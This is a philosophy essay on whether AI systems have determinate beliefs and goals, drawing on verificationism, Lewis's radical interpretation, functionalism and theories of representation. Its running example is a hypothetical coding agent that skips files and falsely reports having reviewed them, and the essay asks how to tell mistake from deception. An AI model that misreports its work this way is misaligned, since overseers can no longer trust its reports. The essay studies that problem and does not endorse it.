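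The argument depends on how brains and empires work. The question would have an answer if consciousness had a sharp onset and there were an independent reason to treat that onset as the relevant one. A similar argument might apply to the exact token at which a coding agent realised that its work was incomplete, if several internal processes registered this at different times and affected different outputs. There could still be a fact about whether the agent had realised it by the end, just as the Empire had certainly heard of the truce by February.

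### Objections and replies

A long-standing objection to the verification principle is that it fails its own test. It does not seem to be true by definition, and no observation would confirm it. Some positivists replied that the principle is a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful", and so is neither true nor false. That avoids the contradiction, but people can decline a proposal, so its defenders then have to show that the principle exposes nonsense that other methods miss.

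Philosophers' favourite example of an untestable hypothesis was that everything doubled in size overnight. Putnam pointed out that if the speed of light had stayed the same, light would appear to travel half as fast the next morning. It is easier to claim that a hypothesis is untestable than to show it, so the claim that no evidence could ever reveal what a model believes should be treated with caution.

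His main argument against behaviourism concerns a community of "super-spartans", who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone else but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, and who mention pain only in calm, pleasant voices. In a more extreme version, the "X-worlders" don't even report pain and pretend not to know what it is. An X-worlder may think "this pain is intolerable" without showing it. If this story is coherent, being in pain does not entail that someone will behave in any particular way, or even that they normally or probably will. The argument extends to belief, because the X-worlders know that they are in pain and hide that too.

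A behaviourist can reply that nobody could distinguish X-worlders from people who really feel no pain, so the story is meaningless. Putnam answers that one could examine their brains. Suppose pain in ordinary people always comes with a characteristic spike of electrical activity, and X-worlders show the same spike. The behaviourist may object that the correlation has been checked only in ordinary people. Putnam concedes this, because a spike could have almost any cause. He then imagines that a simple scheme decodes ordinary people's brain waves into coherent English that matches what they say they are thinking. If the same scheme turned X-worlders' brain waves into complaints about pain, chance would not explain the result, and by far the most likely explanation would be that they were in pain.

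Such evidence could still mislead. Putnam imagines a second set of waves, found only in X-worlders, which decode into gloating about how the first set has fooled the investigators. Anyone who discovered these waves would have reason to doubt the original decoding. But he thinks the mere possibility of an alternative explanation is no reason to withhold judgement until there is a reasonable one. Similarly, astronomers can identify cadmium on the Sun from sunlight without first heating some there.

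All this refutes a verificationism that accepts only behaviour as evidence, but not one that also accepts evidence from brains, because Putnam chose to show that his story can be tested rather than attack the demand for tests. He did think that demand was mistaken.

Facts about the past that left no trace are a problem for verificationists of either kind. There was surely a fact about what an agent computed during a run, even if nobody saved the activations or can reproduce them. The usual reply is to count evidence that someone could have collected at the time. Dennett accepts some traceless facts himself. If he makes a face outside an empty camera obscura, a dark room with a pinhole that projects the scene outside onto a wall, his smirk appears on the wall and vanishes, "an inert historical fact". But he thinks it is contradictory to claim that a man's fame was too brief to have any noticeable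 effect on the world, since being famous consists in having such effects. He offers this as a parallel to the claim that a sensation was conscious too briefly to have any noticeable effect on the mind.

A pattern of activations, like a smirk, occurred whether or not anyone recorded it. Whether the pattern was a belief depends, like fame, at least in part on its effects, here the ones it had or would have had on the agent's reports and choices. Deleting the logs therefore doesn't change whether the agent had the belief, but a state that could never have affected anything is a poor candidate for a belief.

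### Three grades of evidence about an AI system

What verificationism implies about an AI system depends on what counts as possible evidence. An output-only verificationist admits the system's outputs on every possible input. An intervention verificationist also admits its outputs under every possible change to its activations. A training-record verificationist adds the data, rewards and successive weights that produced the system. A version that admits less evidence is stronger, because it dismisses more apparent differences as unreal. All three concern evidence that could exist, so none lets an investigator dismiss a question just because the tests run so far have not favoured one answer.

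Suppose an agent leaves one file unopened but reports that it has reviewed everything. One attribution is that it mistakenly believes it has read the file. The other is that it knows it hasn't, and makes the claim because it expects nobody to check.

Imagine two networks that both behave this way. Each has two internal signals. On ordinary files, one is on when the network has already read the file, and the other is on when nobody will check. If either signal is on, the network skips the file and says that it has read it. The generated file's header always turns on the "already read" signal in network A and the "nobody will check" signal in network B, and the other signal always stays off.

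| Intervention | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| None | skips the file | skips the file |
| Turn off "already read" | opens the file | skips the file |
| Turn off "nobody will check" | skips the file | opens the file |

Both networks skip the file and give the same answers about it whatever the user writes, so no input distinguishes them. For an output-only verificationist, "mistaken" and "deceptive" are either equivalent descriptions of both networks or rival answers to a question that has no correct answer. An intervention verificationist can call A mistaken and B deceptive about this file. That is the better verdict because the difference has practical consequences. A developer who repairs the "already read" signal will fix A but leave B unchanged.

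The verdict relies on labels that investigators established on ordinary files, so the objection about spikes applies to it too. A signal that is only on or off could mean something different in generated files than in ordinary ones. Investigators would have stronger evidence if the signal belonged to a larger set of signals that made sense together, as the decoded waves do.

Dennett's remarks support both sides here. He allows internal evidence, and gives a shopping list in the brain the same standing as one on paper. But he also imagines two people who use entirely different mechanisms to recognise faces, yet do it exactly as well as each other under all experimental conditions. He counts that difference as physiological, too fine to be psychological, and adds that it matters little where one draws the line. The line matters more for networks A and B, because developers routinely alter their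 models' internals.

The training record becomes relevant if a network has only one signal where A and B have two. This could happen if the files that the agent had already read were always the files that nobody would check during training. Turning the signal off makes the agent open the file on either attribution, and no other intervention separates them. The record might still show why skipping such files earned a higher score. If the grader deducted points for reading a file twice, that suggests the signal means "already read". If it deducted points for time spent, regardless of whether the agent had read those files, that suggests the signal means "nobody will check".

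Training could in principle reach the same weights by either route. The two networks would then respond identically to every input, intervention and further round of training, so knowing their different histories would not help anyone predict or control them. That difference could make one network mistaken and the other deceptive only if the content of a state depends on its history, and a verificationist who counts the training record as evidence has simply assumed that it does. Even without that assumption, the record is useful to investigators, because they can never try every input and intervention, and knowing what training rewarded helps them decide which to try.

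## Interpretationism: attitudes as what the best interpretation assigns

Like verificationists, interpretationists are suspicious of beliefs that no possible evidence could reveal, but they also offer an account of what beliefs are. On their view, for a system to have a belief or desire is for the best interpretation of that system to assign it. Whether a coding agent's beliefs are determinate then depends on which facts an interpretation has to fit, and on whether only one interpretation best meets the standards for a good one.

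### Davidson's interpreter and Dennett's stance

Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour, mostly speech, and uses the principle of charity to work out meanings and beliefs together. Davidson wrote that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, *AI Wellbeing*, 2025), and he held the same of belief. Someone could accept his method but reject this claim, and think that the method sometimes misses what the speaker really believes.

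Dennett was more interested in prediction. He distinguished three strategies, which jbkjr illustrates with a housekeeping robot in *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). From the physical stance, one predicts the robot's movements from its parts and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the wiring and assumes the robot will work as its makers intended. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts it will act accordingly.

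By default, the interpreter credits a system with believing the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. If people in a pub discuss AI while a television shows football, those who care only about AI will probably follow the conversation and miss the score. Similarly, if a coding agent needs a port number and has just opened the file containing it, the interpreter should credit the agent with believing that the port is the one in the file.

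Dennett held that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can pick out beliefs, but that beliefs are still objective, because the patterns that make the stance successful exist in the behaviour. "Real Patterns" (1991) develops this idea. Roughly, a pattern is real if describing data with it takes less space than listing the data item by item, even when the description includes a list of exceptions.

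Two interpreters can find different real patterns in the same behaviour. Suppose one assumes that an agent wants to finish its tasks but loses track of long ones, and correctly predicts 92 of its last 100 reports. Another assumes that the agent only wants to appear finished, and also predicts 92, but misses a different eight. Both descriptions are much shorter than a list of the 100 reports, so both capture a real pattern, yet they may disagree about the next report. Whichever interpreter gets that report wrong can treat it as another exception. One interpretation may predict better over many runs, but Dennett accepted that if neither does, there need be no deeper fact that makes one of them the true account of what the subject believes.

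In a comment on jbkjr's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that the past success of the intentional stance does not explain why it should succeed in circumstances unlike any that people have observed. Warnings about AI often concern what a system will do in such circumstances. jbkjr replies that we can require an interpretation to hold in new situations too, but grants that building one takes further assumptions about how the system works inside.

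### Lewis: solving for the rest

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) lets the interpreter use internal physical facts as well as behaviour. He imagines someone who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system but nothing yet about his mind. The physical facts include the state and history of every part of Karl's body, and how these depend on one another. The task is to "solve for the rest": Karl's beliefs and desires, expressed both in his language and in ours, and the truth conditions of his sentences.

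Lewis asks how the physical facts determine the mental facts, not how anyone could discover them. The all-knowing interpreter is just a vivid way to pose that question. Lewis assumes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in their attitudes, so any question about Karl's mind that the physical facts leave open has no answer.

A solution must more or less fit six principles that Lewis draws from common-sense ideas about people. The last column of the table applies them to the agent that skipped four files and wrote "I reviewed all the files".

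| Principle | What it requires | The agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants what we would in his place, given his evidence and training | The log shows which files the agent opened, so it should believe that it skipped four |
| Rationalisation | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | Something the agent wants must make the sentence worth writing |
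| Truthfulness | Karl tries to utter sentences only when they are true, and expects the same of others | The agent should normally write "reviewed" only after a review |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of Karl's sentences | "Reviewed" should not change its meaning arbitrarily from one report to the next |
| Manifestation | What Karl is disposed to say normally reveals what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive | The agent should believe its report unless it has a motive for deception |
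| Triangle | Karl's attitudes are the same in his words and in ours | If the agent's "reviewed" means our "opened", it believes that it opened all the files |

In this case, Charity supports the interpretation on which the agent knows it skipped the files, while Manifestation supports the one on which it believes its report. The interpreter can remove the conflict by attributing to the agent a desire for the user's approval, and so a motive to deceive. Rationalisation doesn't decide between the two interpretations, because the agent has a good reason to write the sentence on either one.

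The order of work matters too. Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true. Lewis prefers to settle Karl's beliefs and desires first, using all of Karl's behaviour and evidence, and then asks what Karl's words mean. In the first step he treats speech as just more behaviour. Lewis suspects that Davidson's problem may be severely indeterminate by itself even if the full problem is not. Lewis's approach suits a coding agent, which opens files and runs commands, better than it suits a chatbot, which does almost nothing but produce text.

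Lewis accepts some indeterminacy. The truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle what each word refers to, and when no interpretation fits all the principles perfectly, several may be equally good compromises. He suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example, and the agent's misleading report may be another. But he refuses to believe that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still differ on beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of sentences. If anyone proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He calls this a credo, and it is a reason to look for more constraints but not evidence that they exist.

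In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis adds that the correct interpretation of Karl comes from the scheme that works best for Karl's kind, such as human beings. His analogy is a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. In a defective calculator, the same state may no longer do its normal job, but it still counts as storing that number because of what it does in calculators of that model.

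A language model's kind is less clear. It might be all the running copies of one trained model, all the models from one company, or all language models. Lewis grants that if different choices of kind favour conflicting schemes, the subject's attitudes are indeterminate to that extent. *of mice and madmen* argues for a far worse consequence, that on Lewis's approach an interpreter could assign anyone any internally consistent set of beliefs and desires. The argument depends on Lewis defining an individual's mental states mainly by what is statistically normal in its population, which other interpretationists need not do.

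### Natural properties and a gerrymandered rival

The six principles also admit some very strange interpretations unless the interpreter prefers certain contents to others. Take an agent that checks code before release. On the ordinary interpretation, it wants the code to be safe and believes that checking makes this more likely. On a rival interpretation, it wants the code to be "safe\*", which means safe if anyone ever finds out how the code behaves and unsafe if nobody does. It also believes that checking makes code more likely to be safe\*. The two interpretations differ only about code whose behaviour nobody will ever discover:

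| | Ordinary interpretation | Rival interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the code is safe if the agent checks it | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Credence that the code is safe if the agent does not | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Value of safe code | 1 | 0 |
| Value of unsafe code | 0 | 1 |
| Expected value of checking | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected value of not checking | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The rival interpretation reverses both the credences and the values, so the expected values stay the same and the agent checks the code either way. The agent's evidence does not favour either interpretation, because it comes only from code whose behaviour somebody has discovered, and "safe" and "safe\*" apply to the same cases there.

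Lewis later excluded such rivals by appealing to natural properties. He held that any set of actual and possible things, however miscellaneous, has a corresponding property (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*). A few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these few. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes how an interpretation's naturalness trades off against its fit with the data.

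"Safe" is far from fundamental physics, but "safe\*" is further, because its definition presumably has to include the one for "safe" and add a condition about who finds out. The two interpretations fit equally well, so this difference favours the ordinary one. Lewis gives another example in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). A charitable interpreter will suppose that someone wants a long life, not that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday and, if they were, a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

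This partly answers the objection that simplicity depends on the interpreter's choice of language, because Lewis measures length in a language he thinks is objectively privileged. People who doubt that such a language exists will regard the preference for simplicity as a convention. Lewis's measure also does little to help choose between the rival interpretations that worry safety researchers. "Complete the task" and "claim to have completed the task" are both ordinary goals, and nobody can define either in terms of mass and charge to see which definition is shorter.

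### Dispositions without an interpreter

Dispositionalists also explain attitudes through behaviour, but they leave out the interpreter. On Robert Stalnaker's version, a desire is a disposition to do what would tend to fulfil it if one's beliefs were true. A belief is a disposition to do what would tend to fulfil one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out, many dispositionalists cannot define belief and desire independently of each other, so they have to assess all of a system's dispositions together. The trade-off between beliefs and goals therefore remains, and a dispositionalist who uses charity to settle it is relying on the interpreter's standards again.

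Eric Schwitzgebel holds that whether a system believes something depends on its dispositions to have conscious experiences as well as its dispositions to act and reason. On his view, a system that behaves and reasons like a believer but has no experiences is a borderline case of belief.

Dispositionalists and interpretationists often reach the same verdict. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a software agent in a simulated town called Smallville, whose initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. An interpretationist attributes the goal because little else would unify those conversations. A dispositionalist attributes it because the agent tends to do whatever would make the party a success.

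### Language models and quasi-beliefs

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), apply interpretationism to language models. They say that beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour well if the resulting predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails this test, since we have no independent way of knowing when the apple will want to. The test is met when we say that a friend buys coffee because she wants some, since this predicts, for instance, that she won't want more after drinking a lot, which nobody could practically work out from atomic physics.

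Suppose a user tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model may reply that Lu does research, teaches, holds office hours and reads French. The model's weights and training explain this reply completely, but nobody can derive it from them by hand. Assuming that the model believes Lu is a French history professor makes the reply much easier to predict. Even fabricated claims can fit this pattern. A model that wrongly places Lu at Harvard may go on to give Lu an office in Cambridge. An interpretationist would stop attributing beliefs about Lu to the model if its answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, and would conclude that it had no beliefs at all if its answers about everything were like that.

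Lederman and Mahowald find some further evidence of intentions in names that a model invents. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a name for the person and describe their life. It produced "Marion Starlight", whose career in the French Revolution matched Robespierre's. The name could not have come to refer to Robespierre through the training text, and on a standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend to refer to someone with it. One could instead deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anybody.

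All this supports the claim that language models have some attitudes, but it is much weaker evidence about which ones they have. A model that believes Lu is a professor and a model that believes it is helping with a story about a professor will give the same list of features. Asking whether Lu exists might distinguish the two, but an interpreter who wants to keep both interpretations can suppose that the model is staying in character.

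In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes language models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that something is so if an appropriate scheme can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief. An interpretationist would say that such a system has the belief. Chalmers uses this condition only to define "quasi-belief", and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs.

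The stipulation lets researchers ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux without first agreeing on whether machines have minds. It doesn't settle which quasi-beliefs a model has. If two appropriate schemes disagree, either the model has incompatible quasi-beliefs or the definition needs a rule for choosing between the schemes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives another reason to look beyond behaviour. Language models acquired their humanlike behaviour by imitating humans, so imitation is always a competing explanation of it, whereas an animal in pain did not learn its reactions by copying other animals.

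### Thought logs

In his paper on propositional interpretability, Chalmers proposes "computational interpretation", which draws on more than behaviour. The interpreter works out a network's attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. Lewis's interpreter was imaginary, but a developer's record of a model comes close to what Chalmers's interpreter would need.

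Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, which means automatically recording a system's attitudes as they change. A full log may be impossible, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on without end. A practical log could keep to active judgements and goals, or to the most important ones. Chalmers illustrates this with a very simple log for a chess program, shown here beside an invented rival:

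| Chalmers's log | A rival log |
|---|---|
| Goal: win this game | Goal: reach a position that scores highly |
| Judgement (credence 0.8): moving Qf8 will win | Judgement (credence 0.8): moving Qf8 will lead to such a position |
| Goal: move Qf8 | Goal: move Qf8 |
| Action: move Qf8 | Action: move Qf8 |

If the program calculates its chances of winning separately from its score for the position, researchers can change one without the other and see which affects its moves. They can't do this if the score is its only estimate of who is winning, because changing the score also changes that estimate.

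*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, turns this kind of tie into a general objection by arguing that several incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well, even when the constraints include ideal rationality. There would then be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to recover, and a log would depend on its maker's choices rather than on facts about the system. It concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or find constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

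The objection relies on Quine and Davidson and does not include a pair of rival logs for any actual AI system. Even if such pairs exist, a defender of thought logging can respond in several ways.

One response is to accept every log that fits equally well. Lewis considered this for Karl and called it the more daring of two options. It is harmless in the chess case, since a program can want both to win and to reach a high-scoring position. But it would mean that the agent that skipped four files both believed and did not believe that the review was complete. An investigator could keep the two logs separate, but still would not know whether the agent had lied.

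Lewis's more cautious option is to keep only what the logs have in common. For the chess program, that includes the goal of moving Qf8, which is enough to predict the move. For the coding agent, it might include a desire that the user accept the report, but leave the belief about the files blank. A log with blanks can still be useful, because investigators can see which questions need more work. The abstract therefore presents too stark a choice between rejecting interpretationism and finding constraints that leave one interpretation.

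Adding constraints is the most promising response when networks differ internally. Two networks can give the same outputs on every input and still respond differently when researchers switch off the signal for "already read", so a log used to predict such results has to describe the two networks differently. A new constraint should improve predictions or have some other independent support. If it does nothing except select one of several equally good interpretations, the log reflects a choice by whoever made it, as stated in the abstract.

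### The lookup table and the thermostat

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine to show that behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which the machine's side reads like a sensible person's. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next reply from it. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* defends the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could match in all their actual and potential behaviour even though only one is intelligent.

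An interpreter who considers only behaviour has to credit Block's machine, a vast lookup table, with a sensible person's beliefs, at least for an hour. Lederman and Mahowald's test also has difficulty with the machine. They deny beliefs to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, because describing it as a lookup table better predicts its mistakes. Block's machine makes no such mistakes until its entries run out, and nobody could predict its replies by reading a table that large. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. This argument would rescue behavioural interpretation only if the machine's behaviour does differ from an intelligent person's.

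Interpretationists who also consider a system's internal states can answer the objection from Block's machine more easily. In his postscripts, Lewis suggests identifying attitudes with physical states of the system. No single state of Block's machine plays the role of a belief that it is raining, because countless separate entries each produce their own suitable reply about umbrellas or wet shoes. Someone could call all those entries together a belief, but the grouping would be highly unnatural, and changing one entry would leave the others unchanged. By contrast, changing one activation pattern in the Othello-playing network made its moves suit a different board.

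Language models cannot be lookup tables of this kind. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words. Even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰ would remain, far more than a model with a trillion weights could store. A model may still have memorised some replies, such as a stock phrase for ending a long task.

Chalmers accepts that a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal, in his generalised sense. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. A thermostat's behaviour is so simple that "It turns the heating on below 70 degrees" already predicts all of it, so attributing a desire for warmth adds nothing.

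A thermostat's supposed goal is also badly indeterminate. The thermostat could be interpreted as wanting the room to be at 70 degrees, its own sensor to be at 70 degrees, or a certain switch to be open. Dennett argued that as a system gains more senses and more ways to act, fewer interpretations fit everything it does. An interpretation of a coding agent that can read files, run tests and answer questions must fit much more behaviour than an interpretation of a thermostat, but more than one may still fit.

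DeVita (2026), in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, thinks that interpretationism still attributes attitudes too freely. In his view, explaining a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying that it wants to clean the flat does not match reality. Words such as "believe" suggest a psychology like that of living things, and he argues that quasi-beliefs are psychological in name only. He proposes neutral terms instead, such as "B-state", for a state that links a query and a store of information to an output with an estimate of certainty.

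Interpretationists can reply that differences from brains alone do not rule out belief. Lederman and Mahowald note that aliens with an entirely different internal architecture could plausibly have beliefs if they behaved much as we do. DeVita's vocabulary may prevent some confusion, but it does not remove the indeterminacy, because an investigator who attributes a B-state to an agent must still say what information the state contains, for example that all the files were opened or that all were read.

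### Charity towards unhuman systems

Charity is a natural assumption about Karl because he resembles his interpreters. Lewis knew that Karl's life might have led him into errors, so he did not require Karl to share our beliefs. In his refined version, a common way of learning from evidence should lead approximately to our beliefs given our evidence, and to Karl's given his. A common set of basic values should likewise account for both our desires and his. Lewis added "approximately" because training can also change how people learn and their basic values.

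For a language model, whose evidence and training were nothing like a person's, the differences could be much larger. An interpreter who assumes that the model shares human values will tend to conclude that it wants to complete its tasks, since a conscientious person would. But if training rewarded convincing reports, the model might consistently pursue those instead. It would still be acting rationally on its beliefs to get what it wants, but charity would have led the interpreter to the wrong goal.

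Chalmers accepts that human psychology may be a misleading guide to AI systems, but he expects them to follow at least some version of the principle that links belief, desire and action. He thinks this principle is plausibly part of what believing and desiring are. This weaker form of charity applies more safely to nonhuman systems, but it allows many more interpretations because it doesn't require the system's beliefs or desires to resemble anyone else's.

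Research on how training shapes a model's goals could help interpreters rule out some of the remaining interpretations. Lewis would not have allowed such findings among his principles, because he held that the principles define belief and desire and so must come from common sense. If interpreters added specialist science, he thought, they would no longer be talking about belief and desire. But common sense is little help in predicting what a system will want after millions of rounds of automatic scoring. Without the research, the weaker form of charity allows interpreters to treat the system either as wanting to finish its work or as wanting to appear to have finished it.

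## Functionalism and theories of representation: content fixed by causes, use and history

Functionalists define an attitude without referring to an interpreter, as whatever inner state plays a certain causal role between inputs, other states and actions. An investigator therefore has to find the state that plays the role. Functionalism gives a clear account of what makes a state a belief but a much less complete account of what the belief is about, so philosophers have proposed several kinds of theory to supply the rest.

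### Defining attitudes by their roles

The standard method comes from the British philosopher Frank Ramsey and from David Lewis. It starts with a psychological theory that describes how mental states interact with inputs, actions and each other. Here is a tiny one about a coding agent and a single file, in which *B* is the belief that it has read the file and *D* is the desire to complete a review:

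- Reading the file causes *B*.
- A request for a review causes *D*.
- *D* without *B* causes the agent to open the file.
- *D* with *B* causes the agent to move on and report the file as read.

The next step is to replace the mental terms with variables and say that something fills their places:

The agent has some state *x*, caused by reading the file, and some state *y*, caused by a request for a review. Having *y* without *x* causes the agent to open the file, while having both causes it to move on and report the file as read.

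The formula contains no mental words. The agent has the belief exactly when it is in a state that fills the place of *x*. More generally, if *T*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) is a complete theory with mental terms *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, a system is in the mental state *t*ᵢ when

∃*x*₁ … ∃*x*ₙ [*T*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) and the system is in *x*ᵢ].

Lewis identified each attitude with the state that fills its role, which might be a pattern of neural activity in a person and a pattern of activations in a language model. Stalnaker had to mention desire to define belief and belief to define desire. Lewis's method removes this circularity by defining both at once in a single formula.

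More than one set of states in a network may fill the functional roles of beliefs and goals if its computation can be divided up in more than one way. No real system fits a psychological theory perfectly, and Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) suggest in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that there may be no determinate fact about how closely a system must approximate common-sense psychology.

Even a perfect fit can leave content undetermined. Reading a file might cause the agent to believe that it has read the file, or that the file needs no more work, and either belief would lead it to move on. A richer theory could distinguish these beliefs by adding effects, such as what the agent does when someone asks about the last line. But no theory can include a separate law for every possible belief. The central laws of psychology are general. For example, anyone who wants *p* and believes that doing *A*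 will bring *p* about tends to do *A*. This law helps distinguish beliefs from desires, because they contribute to action in different ways. But it holds for any *p*, so it can't show which *p* a particular belief is about.

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske therefore hold that a system believes *p* if it has an internal state that represents *p* and plays the role of a belief. They then need a separate theory of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another.

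### Correlation and cause

According to informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about. On Dretske's definition, a state *r* carries the information that *p* when P(*p* | *r*) = 1, given suitable background conditions. Other versions require only that *r* make *p* more probable. These theories explain why researchers treat a successful probe as evidence of representation, since a probe can succeed only if the activations carry information about the property it reads.

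Suppose that cats turn on a certain state in a vision network, and so do foxes at dusk. We would like to say that the state represents cats and that the network sometimes mistakes a fox for one. But on Dretske's definition, the state carries the information that a cat is present only if the probability of a cat, given the state, is 1. Here that probability is less than 1, while the probability of a cat or a fox at dusk is 1. The state therefore carries only the information that one or the other is present, and responding to a fox is not a mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes this as Fodor's disjunction problem, the problem of explaining how a state can have a determinate content when some of its causes are errors.

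Requiring only a higher probability allows even more candidate contents, since the state also makes fur, whiskers and pet owners more probable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or "cat-shaped things", and correlation alone does not determine which of these it represents.

Dretske's own solution was to consider only the information the state carried at the end of the learning period, which for a network would be the end of training. If the training pictures included no foxes, the state is in error when a fox later turns it on. But if every cat in those pictures was indoors, the state carried the information "indoor cat" just as reliably as "cat".

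Fodor proposed a causal theory instead. Zebras cause people to think "zebra", and so do mules painted to look like them. The mules have this effect only because zebras do, while zebras would still have it if nobody painted mules. For Fodor, a concept represents whatever has a causal link to it that explains all the other links and is not explained by them. If foxes activate the network's state only because they resemble cats, the state represents cats. If the network learned to respond to each animal separately, neither link explains the other, and the state seems to represent both.

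Applied literally to a model trained only on text, Fodor's rule awkwardly suggests that the model's "cat" state represents the word "cat" rather than cats. Cats affect the state only because people write about them, so they would lose their influence if the word stopped turning on the state. But if people stopped writing about cats and used the word for something else, it could still turn on the state.

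Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a long causal chain is still a causal chain, and that causal theories have to allow several kinds of connection anyway. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other, because falling air pressure causes both. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. This is a serious difficulty for beliefs about the writer's immediate surroundings, but it matters less for lasting facts, such as the capital of Poland, which a large body of text reports fairly reliably.

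### Structural correspondence

According to structural theories, a set of states can represent a set of things if the states are related to each other as the things are. A map represents a city because the relations between marks on the paper match the relations between places. Similarly, a set of internal states might represent colours if the states for similar colours are close together. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found a modest correspondence of this kind between several language models' activations for colour words and a standard chart of perceived colours.

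A mapping *f* from states to things preserves a relation *R* if there is a relation *S* that holds between *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) whenever *R* holds between *a* and *b*. Such mappings are too easy to find, because we can pair the states one-to-one with any equally large set of objects and define *S* to hold between two objects when *R* holds between the states paired with them. If preserving relations were enough for representation, every set of states would represent every set of objects of the same size.

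Excluding unnatural relations, as Lewis would, rules out many but not all of these correspondences. In Williams's example, distances between activation patterns in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Distance is a perfectly natural relation, but the frog is not thinking about asteroids. Like most defenders of structural theories, Williams adds that the system must exploit the correspondence. Its processing must be sensitive to the relation between its states, and the match with outside things must help explain why it succeeds at its tasks.

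Language models show some evidence of such sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how models answer questions about capital cities, and found that one model moved from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector, or list of numbers, to its activations. When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China" or "Somalia", the model often moved towards "Beijing" or "Mogadishu", though adding it had no effect in 37% of cases.

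Given that result, the states may still represent either countries and their capitals, or the words "Poland" and "Warsaw" and how people combine them. Colour words raise the same question, because the way people use them partly mirrors the colours themselves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that different models may arrange their internal states similarly but be sensitive to different properties of the input. Choosing between these interpretations requires knowing which task the model succeeds at, and that depends on what counts as success.

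### What training selects for

Teleological theories hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and that its function depends on why natural selection or some similar process preserved it. This allows for error. If a state in a frog's visual system has the function of tracking flies, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake, however reliably pellets activate the state.

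The frog is also the best-known difficulty for these theories. Where its ancestors lived, small, dark, moving things were usually flies, and flies were food. A frog that snapped at a small, dark, moving thing was generally also snapping at a fly and at food, so its history does not obviously favour any one of the three as the content of its state. Karen Neander, writing about toads, holds that the state represents small, dark, moving objects, because it evolved to respond to them. Nicholas Shea prefers flies or nutritious objects, because catching those explains why snapping survived. On Neander's view, a toad that swallows a pellet has perceived it correctly but eaten the wrong thing, whereas on Shea's view a frog that does so has failed at its task.

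Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives a network's states functions in much the same way that natural selection gives functions to the states of organisms. They see no reason why it should matter that genetic mutations are random and adjustments to a network's weights are not. Both processes provide a basis for distinguishing what a state is for from what it merely happens to do.

It is less clear whether those functions concern words or the world. In the first stage of training, the score depends only on how well the model predicts the next token. Williams imagines that Poland has just moved its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard the news. "Warsaw" would then be the wrong answer to a question about Poland's capital, but it would still be the most likely next word, so training on ordinary text would reward it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024)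 similarly describes this stage as a task about probabilistic relations between words.

Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world can be a means of predicting words. A model that understands some physics will be better at predicting the text of a physics textbook. Parts of a system often have different functions from the whole. For example, a frog's tongue is for catching food, while a state in its visual system may be for locating flies. The network that learned Othello was trained only to predict moves, but tracking the board helped it do this.

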